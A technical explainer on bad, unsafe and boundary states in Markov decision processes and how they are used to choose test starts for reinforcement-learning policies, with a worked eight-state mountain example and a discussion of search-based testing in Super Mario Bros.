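# Unsafe, bad and boundary states in Markov decision processes, and how they guide the safety testing of learned policies

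## Markov decision processes, policies and what a safety test checks

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where what happens next depends partly on chance. Engineers use MDPs to describe robots, communication protocols, game-playing programs and courses of medical treatment. MDPs are also the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent trained this way can complete thousands of runs and then crash. Investigators will want to know whether the agent chose badly or the crash was unavoidable. MDPs allow an exact answer because investigators can use them to identify the bad states, from which every course of action ends in a crash, and the boundary states one step outside them.

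### The model

A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions available in each state, and a probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The states are the robot's coordinates, and the actions include moves in the four compass directions. "Move east" may take the robot one cell east, but with some probability a navigation component fails and the robot ends up to the north.

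The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include everything that affects those probabilities. For example, if a car's speed affects whether it can stop in time, the state has to include its speed as well as its position.

A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks an action in each state. Under some definitions, the rule can also choose at random or depend on the whole history. From a start state, the policy picks an action, the next state is drawn at random according to *P*, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence is called a run, trace, trajectory or episode.

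Runs end in terminal states. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) divides these into goal states, where the agent has completed its task, and unsafe states, where the safety violation happens. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the example of Frozen Lake, a standard toy problem in which the agent must walk across a grid of ice and the holes are unsafe states. "Unsafe" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A car sliding towards a wall, too fast for its brakes to help, enters an unsafe state only when it hits the wall.

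### The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state

Once the policy and the start state are fixed, only chance determines which path the system takes. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that end in an unsafe state gives the probability that the policy ever reaches one.

Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) define the probability in this way in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, and give a small example in which a system chooses once between two actions. The first action leads to failure A with probability 0.005, to failure B with probability 0.005, and otherwise to a harmless state. The second leads to failure A with probability 0.009 and to failure B with probability 0.001.

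If only failure A counts as unsafe, the best policy takes the first action and fails with probability 0.005, while the worst takes the second and fails with probability 0.009. If both failures count, each action has a total risk of 0.01, and so does any mixture of the two. About one run in a hundred will then end badly under any policy, so a tester would be wrong to blame the policy for such a run.

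Each state has a risk under the given policy, a minimum risk over all policies and a maximum risk over all policies. Bao and colleagues seek the maximum because, in their setting, an unknown or even hostile component may make the choices, and the safety requirement has to hold whatever it does. The minimum is more useful for judging a particular policy. This minimum risk is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from the given state. If the tested policy has a higher risk, the excess comes from its own choices.

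Both extremes obey an equation that ties each state to its successors. Write *V*(*s*) for the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s*. Then *V*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is itself unsafe, and otherwise, as Brázdil and colleagues set out,

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *V*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all next states *s′*. For the minimum risk, put "min" in place of "max". The equation can have more than one solution, and the smallest is the right one. Take a harmless state whose only action leads back to itself. The equation then reads *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*), which any number satisfies, but an agent that stays put forever never crashes, so the answer has to be 0.

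A linear program finds either extreme in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Some policy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the optimum, so there is no need to search through more elaborate policies. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists both facts as well-known results.

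An event can have probability 1 without being certain to happen. If you toss a fair coin forever, the probability that the first *n* tosses all come up heads is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so tails eventually comes up with probability 1. An endless row of heads is still possible, because any toss can come up heads. Mathematicians therefore say that tails comes up *almost surely*, and would say *surely* only if every possible sequence contained a tail.

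Loops in an MDP work like repeated coin flips. Suppose every action in some state leads to a crash with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state. A run that stays there forever is possible but has probability 0, so the minimum risk of the state is 1.

Real tests stop after a fixed number of steps, so a test can pass from a state where the agent will eventually crash with probability 1. For example, if the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 at each step, the agent eventually crashes with probability 1, but it survives the first 500 steps with probability about 0.61. A 500-step test from that state would therefore pass more often than it fails.

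### Learned policies and rare failures

For large problems, the policy is usually learned rather than written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and the agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that lead to more reward. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action.

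The agent learns from rewards, without being told which action was right. Training often accounts for safety only through one term in the reward. For example, in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, a crash subtracts 100 points and a good landing adds 100. Because the expected return is an average, a rare disaster barely changes it.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran well-trained agents on four standard control tasks, each from 100,000 random starts. The agent for Cart Pole, which has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, failed 226 times. A successful run in that task earns exactly 500 points, so the agent would have averaged 498.9 even if the failed runs had earned nothing. The agents for Lunar Lander, Mountain Car (in which a car must rock its way up a hill) and a walking humanoid failed 164, 56 and 112 times. An agent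 can therefore have an almost perfect average score and still fail many times. The figures do not show how common such agents are, because Lin and colleagues repeated the training until each agent failed at least once and fewer than 500 times.

Finding these failures from random starts also takes many runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that one needs at least *N* runs to be confident that a policy fails less often than once in *N*. Even *N* runs are too few, because a policy that fails once in *N* runs on average has about a 37 percent chance of completing *N* runs without failing. One of their simulated humanoids, trained for 300,000 runs, fell about once in 110,000 runs.

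Uesato and colleagues then trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, and started the finished agent from the positions where the network predicted failure was most likely. Across five humanoid agents, choosing starting positions this way cut the median number of runs needed to find a failure from about 110,000 to 33. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

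Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because trained agents struggle in states unlike those they met in training. States just short of a crash are likely to be among these, since a good policy seldom enters them and its training therefore includes few examples of recovering from them.

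### Testing, verification and access to the environment

Testing a policy means putting it in a chosen state, letting it run and observing what happens. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a start state together with a key that fixes all the random draws, and the test oracle as a function that takes the finished run and returns pass or fail. Fixing the draws makes every failure repeatable, which helps with debugging, but each verdict then reflects only one set of draws. Tappler and colleagues instead leave the draws random and execute every test several times, so that they can report how often the policy fails from a given state.

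Verification aims for a proof, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides it into step-wise and multi-step forms. Step-wise verification takes a region of inputs, such as all the sensor readings that an obstacle straight ahead might produce when noise is included, and proves that the network never outputs "forward" for any of them. This requires no model of the environment, but the proof covers only that one decision. Multi-step verification checks whether any run of the policy in its environment can reach an unsafe state. This requires knowing how the environment behaves or having a conservative approximation of it.

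Proof takes a lot of computation. Even the step-wise problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Testing scales much better but establishes less. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that tests can reveal bugs but never show that there are none (quoted in University of Washington course slides on testing). A proof is also limited, because it covers only the states and dynamics in the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the guarantee no longer applies.

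How far anyone can get with either method depends on their access to the environment, and there are three levels to keep apart.

A full model gives every transition probability, so one can calculate the minimum risk of each state unless the model is too large. According to Brázdil and colleagues, linear programming often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states, and the standard iterative alternative runs out of time or memory beyond a few million.

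With a simulator, the tester can't see the probabilities but can try an action and observe the result as often as time allows. The conclusions are therefore statistical. An estimate will be close to the true value with high probability, but there is always a small chance that it is badly wrong.

A tester with only recorded data has a fixed list of what happened to somebody else, with each entry giving the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) names healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where people train policies on such records because interaction is slow, expensive or dangerous. Ordinary testing is ruled out here. For example, no one may bring a patient close to death to see what the policy would prescribe. If no doctor ever gave a certain drug to patients in a certain condition, the records hold no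 direct evidence of the drug's effect on them.

### Which states, and which failures

Random starts waste most test runs on easy situations. The most dangerous starting states are not all useful either, because in some of them the agent cannot avoid violating safety. Tappler and colleagues leave those states out of their tests, since the result would reveal nothing about what the agent has learned.

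Lin and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of a valid test, which requires that some sequence of actions would have passed it. They checked that the hardest starts in their four tasks meet this condition, and concluded that every failure they found was due to the agent's actions. When transitions are random, the condition is weaker than it seems. A sequence of actions may succeed only because it happens to suit the random outcomes, which no policy can predict. This problem doesn't arise in Cart Pole, where nothing random happens after the start, but it does arise on a slippery grid.

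Another, looser standard is based on who caused the failure. Krasowski and colleagues describe how work on autonomous driving and robotics often settles for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which the agent is not at fault for an inevitable violation caused by another party. But whether a violation counts as inevitable depends on the state from which one starts counting. A collision that was inevitable one second before impact may have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier, by keeping more distance.

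A tester must therefore decide which states to run the policy from and which of the resulting failures to blame on the policy. Both decisions depend on what the best possible policy could have done from the same state.

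## The definitions, worked out on an eight-state example

The best result any policy can achieve from a state depends only on the MDP, so a tester with a full model can compute it before running the tested policy. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues base their safety tests on two sets of states defined this way. Eight states are enough to show how the sets work and where their definitions give odd results.

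### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

Tappler and colleagues assume a finite MDP. Write *U* for the set of its unsafe states.

The set *B* of bad states is

*B* = { *s* : under every policy, a run from *s* reaches *U* with probability 1 }.

"Every policy" includes the best one, so an agent in a bad state cannot avoid *U* however well it chooses its actions. Whether a state is bad does not depend on the policy being tested. Every unsafe state is also bad, because a run that starts there has already reached *U*.

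A boundary state is not bad, but one step can lead from it to a bad state:

boundary states = { *s* ∉ *B* : *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) > 0 for some action *a* and some *s′* in *B* }.

One such action is enough, and so is any positive probability. The definition puts no condition on other actions in *s*, which may all be harmless or may not exist.

If *m*(*s*) is the minimum risk of *s*, then *s* is bad exactly when *m*(*s*) = 1. A state has no safe policy when *m*(*s*) > 0, meaning that every policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state from it. The set *N* of all such states contains every bad state, and it may also contain states from which a good policy usually avoids unsafe states.

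### A walk over an icy mountain

Suppose a walker wants to cross a mountain that has a road, a rotten bridge, a hut to shelter in, and an icy slope below the road.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | road | Path |
| | shelter | Hut |
| | bridge | Bridge |
| Path | slow | Fork |
| | fast | Fork (0.8) or Slide (0.2) |
| Fork | left | Goal |
| | right | Slide |
| Bridge | cross | Slide (0.9) or Goal (0.1) |
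| Hut | stay | Hut |
| Slide | brake | Slide (0.5) or Crash (0.5) |
| | let go | Crash |

Goal and Crash are terminal, and Crash is the only unsafe state.

The minimum risks are easiest to find by working backwards from Crash, which has risk 1, and Goal, which has risk 0. In Slide, letting go leads straight to Crash. Braking leads to Crash with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the walker in Slide, so the risk *x* of always braking satisfies *x* = 0.5 · *x* + 0.5 · 1, which gives *x* = 1. The minimum risk in Slide is therefore 1, and braking only delays the crash from one step to an average of two.

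Bridge has a single action, so its risk is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. At Fork, going left is certain to lead to Goal, so the minimum risk is 0. At Path, the minimum risk is also 0, because going slowly leads to Fork, while going fast carries a risk of at least 0.2. The walker never leaves Hut, so its risk is 0. Start also has risk 0, because it has two actions that lead to states of risk 0.

| State | Minimum risk | Bad | No safe policy | Boundary state | One step outside *N* |
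|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | | | yes |
| Path | 0 | | | yes | yes |
| Fork | 0 | | | yes | yes |
| Bridge | 0.9 | | yes | yes | |
| Hut | 0 | | | | |
| Slide | 1 | yes | yes | | |
| Crash | 1 | yes | yes | | |
| Goal | 0 | | | | |

The bad states are {Slide, Crash}, the states with no safe policy are {Bridge, Slide, Crash}, and the boundary states are {Path, Fork, Bridge}. The last column shows the result of the same one-step test on the larger set *N*, which is {Start, Path, Fork}.

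### Why the two borders differ

Path and Fork lie on the borders of both *N* and *B*, because each has an action that can lead to Slide, which is in both sets. The borders differ because of Bridge. A walker on the bridge can no longer be sure of surviving but is not certain to crash, so Bridge is in *N* but not in *B*. Bridge is therefore a boundary state, and Start, the state just before it, is on the border of *N*.

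*N* and *B* can differ only if some action has a random outcome. If every action had a single possible outcome, each policy would produce a single run from each state, and that run would either reach an unsafe state or not. Every minimum risk would then be 0 or 1, so *N* and *B* would be the same set, with the same border.

The gap matters when a tester has to identify the decision that led to a crash. A walker who takes the bridge and crashes made the mistake at Start, where two other actions were safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) calls such a decision a fault. Start is not a boundary state, so a tester who runs the policy only from boundary states never sees the walker make that decision.

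Bridge causes the opposite problem. A walker who starts from Path or Fork can avoid crashing by choosing the safe action, "slow" at Path or "left" at Fork, but Bridge has no safe action. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs from each of the three boundary states. A perfect policy will fail about 90 times, always from Bridge, for a failure rate of 30 percent. A careless policy that goes fast at Path and left at Fork will fail about 110 times, or 37 percent. The two rates are close, even though the careless policy takes an avoidable one-in-five risk of crashing from Path.

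A tester who knows the minimum risk at each state can subtract it from the policy's risk there. The perfect policy then has an excess risk of 0 everywhere, while the careless one has an excess risk of 0.2 at Path. A tester who doesn't know the minimum risks should at least separate boundary states that have a safe action from those that have none.

### Finding the sets without any arithmetic

We can find *B* and *N* from just the graph of the MDP, which shows which states each action can lead to, without computing any probabilities. For this purpose, we treat every terminal state as having an action that leads back to that state.

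1. Start with all the states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each action can lead to a state outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out. Call the remaining set *T*. The states outside *T* have no safe policy.
4. Now work backwards from *T*. Add any state with an action that can lead into the set collected so far, and repeat until there is nothing to add. The states still missing cannot reach *T* at all, and they are the bad states.

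On the mountain, step 1 keeps every state except Crash. The first round of removals takes out Slide, because both of its actions can lead to Crash. The second round removes Bridge, which stayed in the first round because Slide was still in the set. Every remaining state has an action that keeps the walker in the set: "road" at Start, "slow" at Path, "left" at Fork, "stay" in Hut and the added loop at Goal. So *T* is {Start, Path, Fork, Hut, Goal}. Step 4 adds Bridge, because crossing sometimes leads to Goal, but cannot add Slide or Crash.

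*T* is the largest set of states outside *U* in which some action keeps every possible next state in the set. A walker in *T* who always takes such an action never leaves *T* and so never crashes. The walker can stay in such a set without standing still, for example by going round in circles. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, but it can circle. In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) had to keep such a drone between 50 and 120 metres above alpine terrain, with a minimum turning radius of about 67 metres. They looked for places where the drone could fly a full circle without leaving that band. If it can fly the circle once, it can repeat it forever, so any position with a clear route to such a circle is also safe.

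The standard source for the algorithm is *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues on probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that involve chance. The tutorial finds *T* by first finding the states outside it. It starts with the target states, here the unsafe ones, and keeps adding states in which every action can lead into the set so far. The states never added make up *T*. To find the states of minimum risk 1, it starts with everything outside *T* and keeps removing states that have an action leading out of the remaining set.

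The model checker PRISM performs both computations before any numerical work, under the names Prob0E and Prob1A. The first finds the states from which some policy has probability 0 of reaching the target, and the second finds those from which every policy has probability 1. Forejt and colleagues explain that doing this first reduces rounding errors and saves time. It also removes the ambiguity that states like Hut cause in the equation for minimum risk, because once every state in *T* has the value 0, the equations for the remaining states have only one solution.

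Schmalz and Jain give a version of the first stage that runs in time proportional to the number of transitions. They call only the states of *N*, such as Crash, unsafe. Their algorithm keeps a list of states known to have no safe policy, starting with Crash. It repeatedly takes a state off the list, marks every action that can lead there, and adds any state whose actions are all marked. Processing Crash marks both actions in Slide, so Slide joins the list. Processing Slide marks "fast", "right" and "cross". Bridge, whose only action is "cross", then joins the list, and processing it marks "bridge" at Start, the last action to be marked. The marked actions at Start, Path and Fork are exactly the choices that would be faults.

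A linear-time algorithm is little help when there are too many states to list. Schmalz and Jain's test problems have up to 80 whole-number variables with an upper limit of 70. If each variable can take 70 values, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. The algorithm ran out of memory while still listing the states in which the failure happens. A version that used a compact data structure for large sets got past that point, but also ran out of memory after a few backward steps.

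### Why the probabilities do not matter, and why the model has to be finite

If the bridge gave way only one time in ten, its minimum risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but the sets would stay the same because they depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. The walker can survive from a state in *T* even with the worst luck, and cannot reach *T* from a bad state even with the best. Schmalz and Jain describe the worst-luck condition as a game in which an opponent picks the outcome of every action.

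A state with no route to *T* leads to a crash with probability 1, not just with some positive probability, though this is less obvious. Let *p* be the smallest positive probability in the model and *k* the number of rounds in which states dropped out during the construction of *T*. A state drops out when each of its actions leads with probability at least *p* to an unsafe state or a state that dropped out earlier. From any state outside *T*, the probability of a crash within *k* steps is therefore at least *pᵏ* under any policy.

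An agent that cannot reach *T* faces that chance again every *k* steps. It survives *j* stretches of *k* steps with probability at most (1 − *pᵏ*)ʲ, which shrinks towards 0 as *j* grows. The crash can still take many steps, because *pᵏ* may be tiny.

The argument relies on there being finitely many states, which guarantees a smallest positive probability and a finite number of rounds. It can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose a gambler starts with one coin and bets one coin at a time until the money runs out, with one state for each possible fortune. A long enough losing streak leads to ruin from every fortune, so *T* is empty and the algorithm would call every state bad.

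That is correct if the gambler wins half the bets or fewer. But if the gambler wins 60 percent of them, the probability *r* of ever losing the single coin satisfies *r* = 0.4 + 0.6 · *r*², because after a win the gambler has to lose two coins, one after the other. The smaller solution is *r* = 2/3, so one gambler in three is never ruined. The two cases have the same graph and differ only in the odds. The bound *pᵏ* fails because the losing streak needed to ruin the gambler gets longer as the gambler gets richer.

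According to *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009), a gambler who keeps repeating the same bet is ruined with probability 1 exactly when the bet can lose money and its average gain is not positive. Whether a run eventually leaves every state for good can likewise depend on the transition probabilities as well as the graph, as *Transience in Countable MDPs* (2020) points out.

### When "bad" means "cannot reach the goal"

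Many people would describe a hopeless state as one from which the goal is unreachable. This description is easier to check than a statement about all policies, and the two are equivalent under one condition.

**Lemma.** If every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from every state, then the bad states are exactly those from which no goal state is reachable.

*Proof.* Suppose first that a goal is reachable from *s*. A shortest route to it visits no state twice, so some policy takes the route's action in each state along it. With positive probability, this policy follows the whole route to the goal, where the run ends without crashing. The risk from *s* under this policy is therefore below 1, so *s* is not bad.

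Now suppose that no goal is reachable from *s*, and take any policy. By assumption the run ends in a terminal state with probability 1. That state cannot be a goal, so it is unsafe. This holds for every policy, so *s* is bad. ∎

Only the second half uses the condition, and Hut shows why it is needed. Goal cannot be reached from Hut, but a walker who stays there never crashes, so Hut has a minimum risk of 0 and belongs to *T*. Without Hut, every run eventually ends, and the states that cannot reach Goal are Slide and Crash, as the lemma requires.

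A run that times out ends without reaching a goal or an unsafe state. If the tester regards timeouts as harmless, the lemma holds only if they count as goals.

The lemma allows a tester to look for bad states by searching for the goal, which makes the sampling search in Super Mario Bros. possible. Finding a route to the goal proves that a state is not bad, but failing to find one proves that the state is bad only if the search has covered every possibility. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* describes the same limitation for robots. A program can check only some of a robot's infinitely many possible trajectories, so it may wrongly report that a collision is unavoidable, but it is right whenever it finds a way to avoid one.

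### One chance in a million

Suppose braking in Slide now leads to Goal with probability 0.000001, to Crash with probability 0.499999, and leaves the walker in Slide with probability 0.5. The risk *x* of a walker who always brakes satisfies *x* = 0.5 · *x* + 0.499999, so *x* = 0.999998, which means that two walkers in a million survive the slide on average.

The change makes no practical difference, but Slide is no longer bad. Crash is now the only bad state, and only Slide leads to it in one step, so Slide becomes the only boundary state, replacing Path, Fork and Bridge. A tester who starts every run from a boundary state would now always start in Slide, where the walker's situation is already hopeless, and would never test the two states in which a careful choice saves the walker.

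A tester who could only try the brake and watch the result might miss the escape, because they would need about three million tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once.

The larger set *N* stays the same under this change, because a slide with a one-in-a-million escape still has no safe policy. But if going left at Fork leads to Crash with probability 0.000001, no policy can rule out a crash from Fork, or from Path, which leads there. Both states then join *N*, and its border shrinks to Start. Most real environments contain some tiny chances of rescue, which can empty the set of bad states, and some tiny chances of disaster, which can fill *N*.

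The usual fix is to set a threshold λ and call a state bad if its minimum risk is at least λ. The boundary states are then those with minimum risk below λ from which one step can lead to a bad state.

| λ | Original: states at or above λ | Original: border | With the tiny escape: states at or above λ | With the tiny escape: border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slide, Crash | Path, Fork, Bridge | Crash | Slide |
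| 0.99 | Slide, Crash | Path, Fork, Bridge | Slide, Crash | Path, Fork, Bridge |
| 0.9 | Bridge, Slide, Crash | Start, Path, Fork | Slide, Crash | Path, Fork, Bridge |
| 0.5 | Bridge, Slide, Crash | Start, Path, Fork | Bridge, Slide, Crash | Start, Path, Fork |

With a threshold of 0.99, the tiny escape makes no difference, as one would want. A threshold of 0.5 picks out the states with no safe policy instead of the bad ones. At 0.9 the escape matters again, because it lowers the minimum risk of Bridge from 0.9 to 0.8999982. A threshold only moves the jump to a different value, where one hopes few states lie.

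The threshold λ is arbitrary. The MDP doesn't determine whether it should be 0.99 or 0.5, yet the choice determines whether the tester counts Bridge as hopeless. The graph is also no longer enough, so the tester needs the actual probabilities and a numerical method, which introduces errors. In one of Forejt and colleagues' examples, the computation stops once no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, and one result is still 0.0015 away from the true value of 0.75. An error that small can put a state on the wrong side of the threshold only if the state's true value is very close to it.

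In robotics, Althoff and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no set with a probability because a robot in a pedestrian zone cannot know what the people around it will do next, and whether it can still avoid a collision depends on that. If the robot stayed out of every state in which a collision might prove unavoidable, it would have to stop and wait far too often. Althoff and colleagues estimate the collision probability under the robot's best possible trajectory, so the planner can accept some risk. The estimate is a lower bound because at each moment it counts only the most dangerous person or object nearby. They prove that it equals 1 exactly in the states where a collision is inevitable.

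When runs can be very long, a threshold on the risk can fail to separate a state where a crash is likely soon from one where it is likely only after a very long time. Suppose that at each step the hut has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing on the walker, and count a collapse as a crash. The minimum risk of Hut then rises from 0 to 1, although the collapse takes a million steps on average. Every threshold up to 1 puts Hut in the same class as Slide. Counting only crashes within a fixed number of steps separates the two states again. Over 500 steps, the risk is about 0.0005 in Hut and practically 1 in Slide. But the tester must then choose the number of steps, which is arbitrary, as well as the threshold.

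### The same idea in robotics, planning and control

Roboticists call the bad states of a moving robot inevitable collision states. *Inevitable Collision States*, which introduced the idea, defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Planning researchers use the term dead end. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) defines a dead end as a state that the agent can reach but from which it cannot reach a goal. For models with chance, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines dead ends as states from which every policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. Hut is a dead end by either definition, so dead ends and bad states coincide only under the condition of the lemma. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) extended a standard class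 of planning models that had assumed the goal was reachable from every state, which ruled out disasters such as an aeroplane crashing in a storm. Control engineers use the term backward reachable tube, or backward reachable set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which a system will enter the failure set within a given time, whatever controls are applied, under the worst possible outside disturbances.

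The control engineers' tube corresponds to *N*, not *B*, because its definition accounts for disturbances. With the worst luck, the bridge always gives way, so Bridge lies in the tube even though one walker in ten gets across. "Inevitable" in a control paper therefore usually means "inevitable with the worst luck". *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) uses "backward reachable set" more loosely, for the states from which the agent's current behaviour leads to a failure within a few steps. Another policy might have been safe from those states, so the set depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment.

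Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found that people can mistake one of these sets for another without noticing. They studied methods that infer from an expert's safe runs which states the expert was avoiding. They proved that, under idealised conditions, these methods learn the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set, which for an expert driving through a forest would be the positions of the trees. In the mountain example, an expert who never risks a crash stays out of Bridge, Slide and Crash alike, so we cannot tell from recordings of the expert in which of the three the accident happens. The tube also depends on how the system moves. A car with better brakes has fewer states from which it cannot avoid the same trees, so a set learned from one car may be wrong for another.

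## Super Mario Bros: finding boundary states by search and testing from them

A tester who has only a simulator cannot compute the bad states the way we did for the mountain. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to find some boundary states by playing the simulator. Tappler and colleagues tried it on Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs from left to right through a level and has to jump over pits and enemies. States in which the player loses a life are unsafe, and the end of the level is the goal.

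### A search that turns back at every failure

The tested policy plays no part in the first step. Instead, a depth-first search plays the game, following one line of play as far as it goes before trying another:

1. Try an action in the current state. If it leads to a state not visited before, move there and do the same again.
2. On reaching an unsafe state, go back one state and try something else.
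3. After trying every action in a state without reaching the goal, write the state off and go back one state further.
4. Stop on reaching the goal.

The visited states that the search did not write off form a path from the start to the goal. This path, together with its actions, is the reference trace. It has to reach the goal but may do so inefficiently. The search then marks a state on the trace as a boundary state if it wrote off one of that state's successors. Unsafe states count as written off.

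In the paper's example, the search visits eleven states, *s*₀ to *s*₁₀, using two actions, *a* and *b*. Action *a* leads from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and then to *s*₂. The search continues through *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅ without finding the goal, so it rules out *s*₂ to *s*₅ and returns to *s*₁. It then tries *b*, which leads to *s*₆, and from there *a* leads to *s*₇. The search visits *s*₈ and *s*₉ without finding the goal, returns to *s*₇ and tries *b*, which leads to the goal, *s*₁₀. The reference trace is *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₆, *s*₇, *s*₁₀, and the boundary states are *s*₁ and *s*₇, the two states the search had to return to.

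### When the marked states are true boundary states

Tappler and colleagues state that every state marked this way is a boundary state under the formal definition. This is correct if the search has covered every possible outcome of the actions it tried, no run can return to an earlier state, and every run ends in a goal or an unsafe state.

To see why, take the written-off states in the order the search wrote them off. Every successor of such a state is either unsafe or already written off, because without loops the search cannot still be exploring that successor. So no written-off state has a route to the goal, and by the lemma in the previous section every written-off state is bad. A state on the reference trace has a route to the goal, so it is not bad. If one step can lead from it to a written-off state, it is a boundary state.

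Even then, the search finds only some of the boundary states, and which ones depends on the order in which it tries the actions. On the mountain, a search that tries actions in the order of the table goes from Start to Path, Fork and Goal without a mistake, so it marks none of the three boundary states.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the search is not guaranteed to find any boundary states and can take a lot of computation when the task is difficult. The mountain example confirms the first point. In Super Mario Bros., though, the search was quick. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, ran it on the first four levels, and it took between 8 and 153 seconds on average. It produced 16 test cases for Level 4 and 31 for Level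 3, a fairly short level with many pits.

### How often to repeat each action

When an action can have several outcomes, one try shows only one of them, so the search repeats each action before giving up on it. Tappler and colleagues cite *Learning Nondeterministic Mealy Machines* (Khalili and Tacchella, 2014) for this idea. Khalili and Tacchella inferred models of systems whose responses vary, including a file-transfer server.

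Suppose an outcome has probability *p*. One try misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see the outcome with probability at least *c*, we need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *c*.

Now take logarithms and divide by log(1 − *p*). This number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*).

Tappler and colleagues set *p* to the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. For *c* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the formula gives 21.9, so the search has to try each action 22 times. They say this is enough for 90 percent confidence that the search has visited any reachable state.

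But the derivation covers only one outcome of one action. Suppose the search has to find 100 outcomes, each from a different action and each with probability 0.1. With 22 tries per action, it will miss about ten on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is about 1 in 32,000.

A union bound gives a number of tries that is large enough. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of missing any of *m* outcomes is at most *m*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Keeping this below 1 − *c* requires

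*n* ≥ log((1 − *c*) / *m*) / log(1 − *p*).

For 100 outcomes this comes to 66 tries, three times as many as before. The number grows slowly after that, and 110 tries are enough for 10,000 outcomes.

Not knowing *p* is a bigger problem. A tester who has only a simulator has to guess the smallest probability, and guessing too high can mean missing a rare outcome. If an outcome has probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, 22 tries will reveal it only about 20 percent of the time.

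Missing an outcome can make the search mislabel states, as in the example of the bridge on the mountain. Suppose the search tries the bridge first and repeats the crossing 22 times. In about one search in ten, the walker never gets across. The search then treats Bridge as bad and wrongly marks Start as a boundary state. Bridge has a minimum risk of 0.9, so it is not bad.

In the other nine searches, the walker gets across at least once, and the search returns "bridge, cross" as its reference trace. This trace reaches the goal, but the same actions succeed only one time in ten. When outcomes are random, a reference trace proves only that success is possible from the states along it.

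### Harmless dead ends and loops

The search can also mark the wrong states even when it has explored every outcome. Suppose it tries "shelter" first at Start. It enters Hut, where the only action leads back to Hut, so it finds nothing new and writes Hut off. It then returns to Start and reaches Goal by the road. Under the paper's rule, Start now counts as a boundary state because it has a written-off successor. But Start is not a boundary state, because Hut is the harmless dead end to which the lemma does not apply.

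The paper's pseudocode avoids this error by accident, because the loop that marks boundary states never checks the initial state. If the walk began one state earlier, in a car park, the pseudocode would mark Start too.

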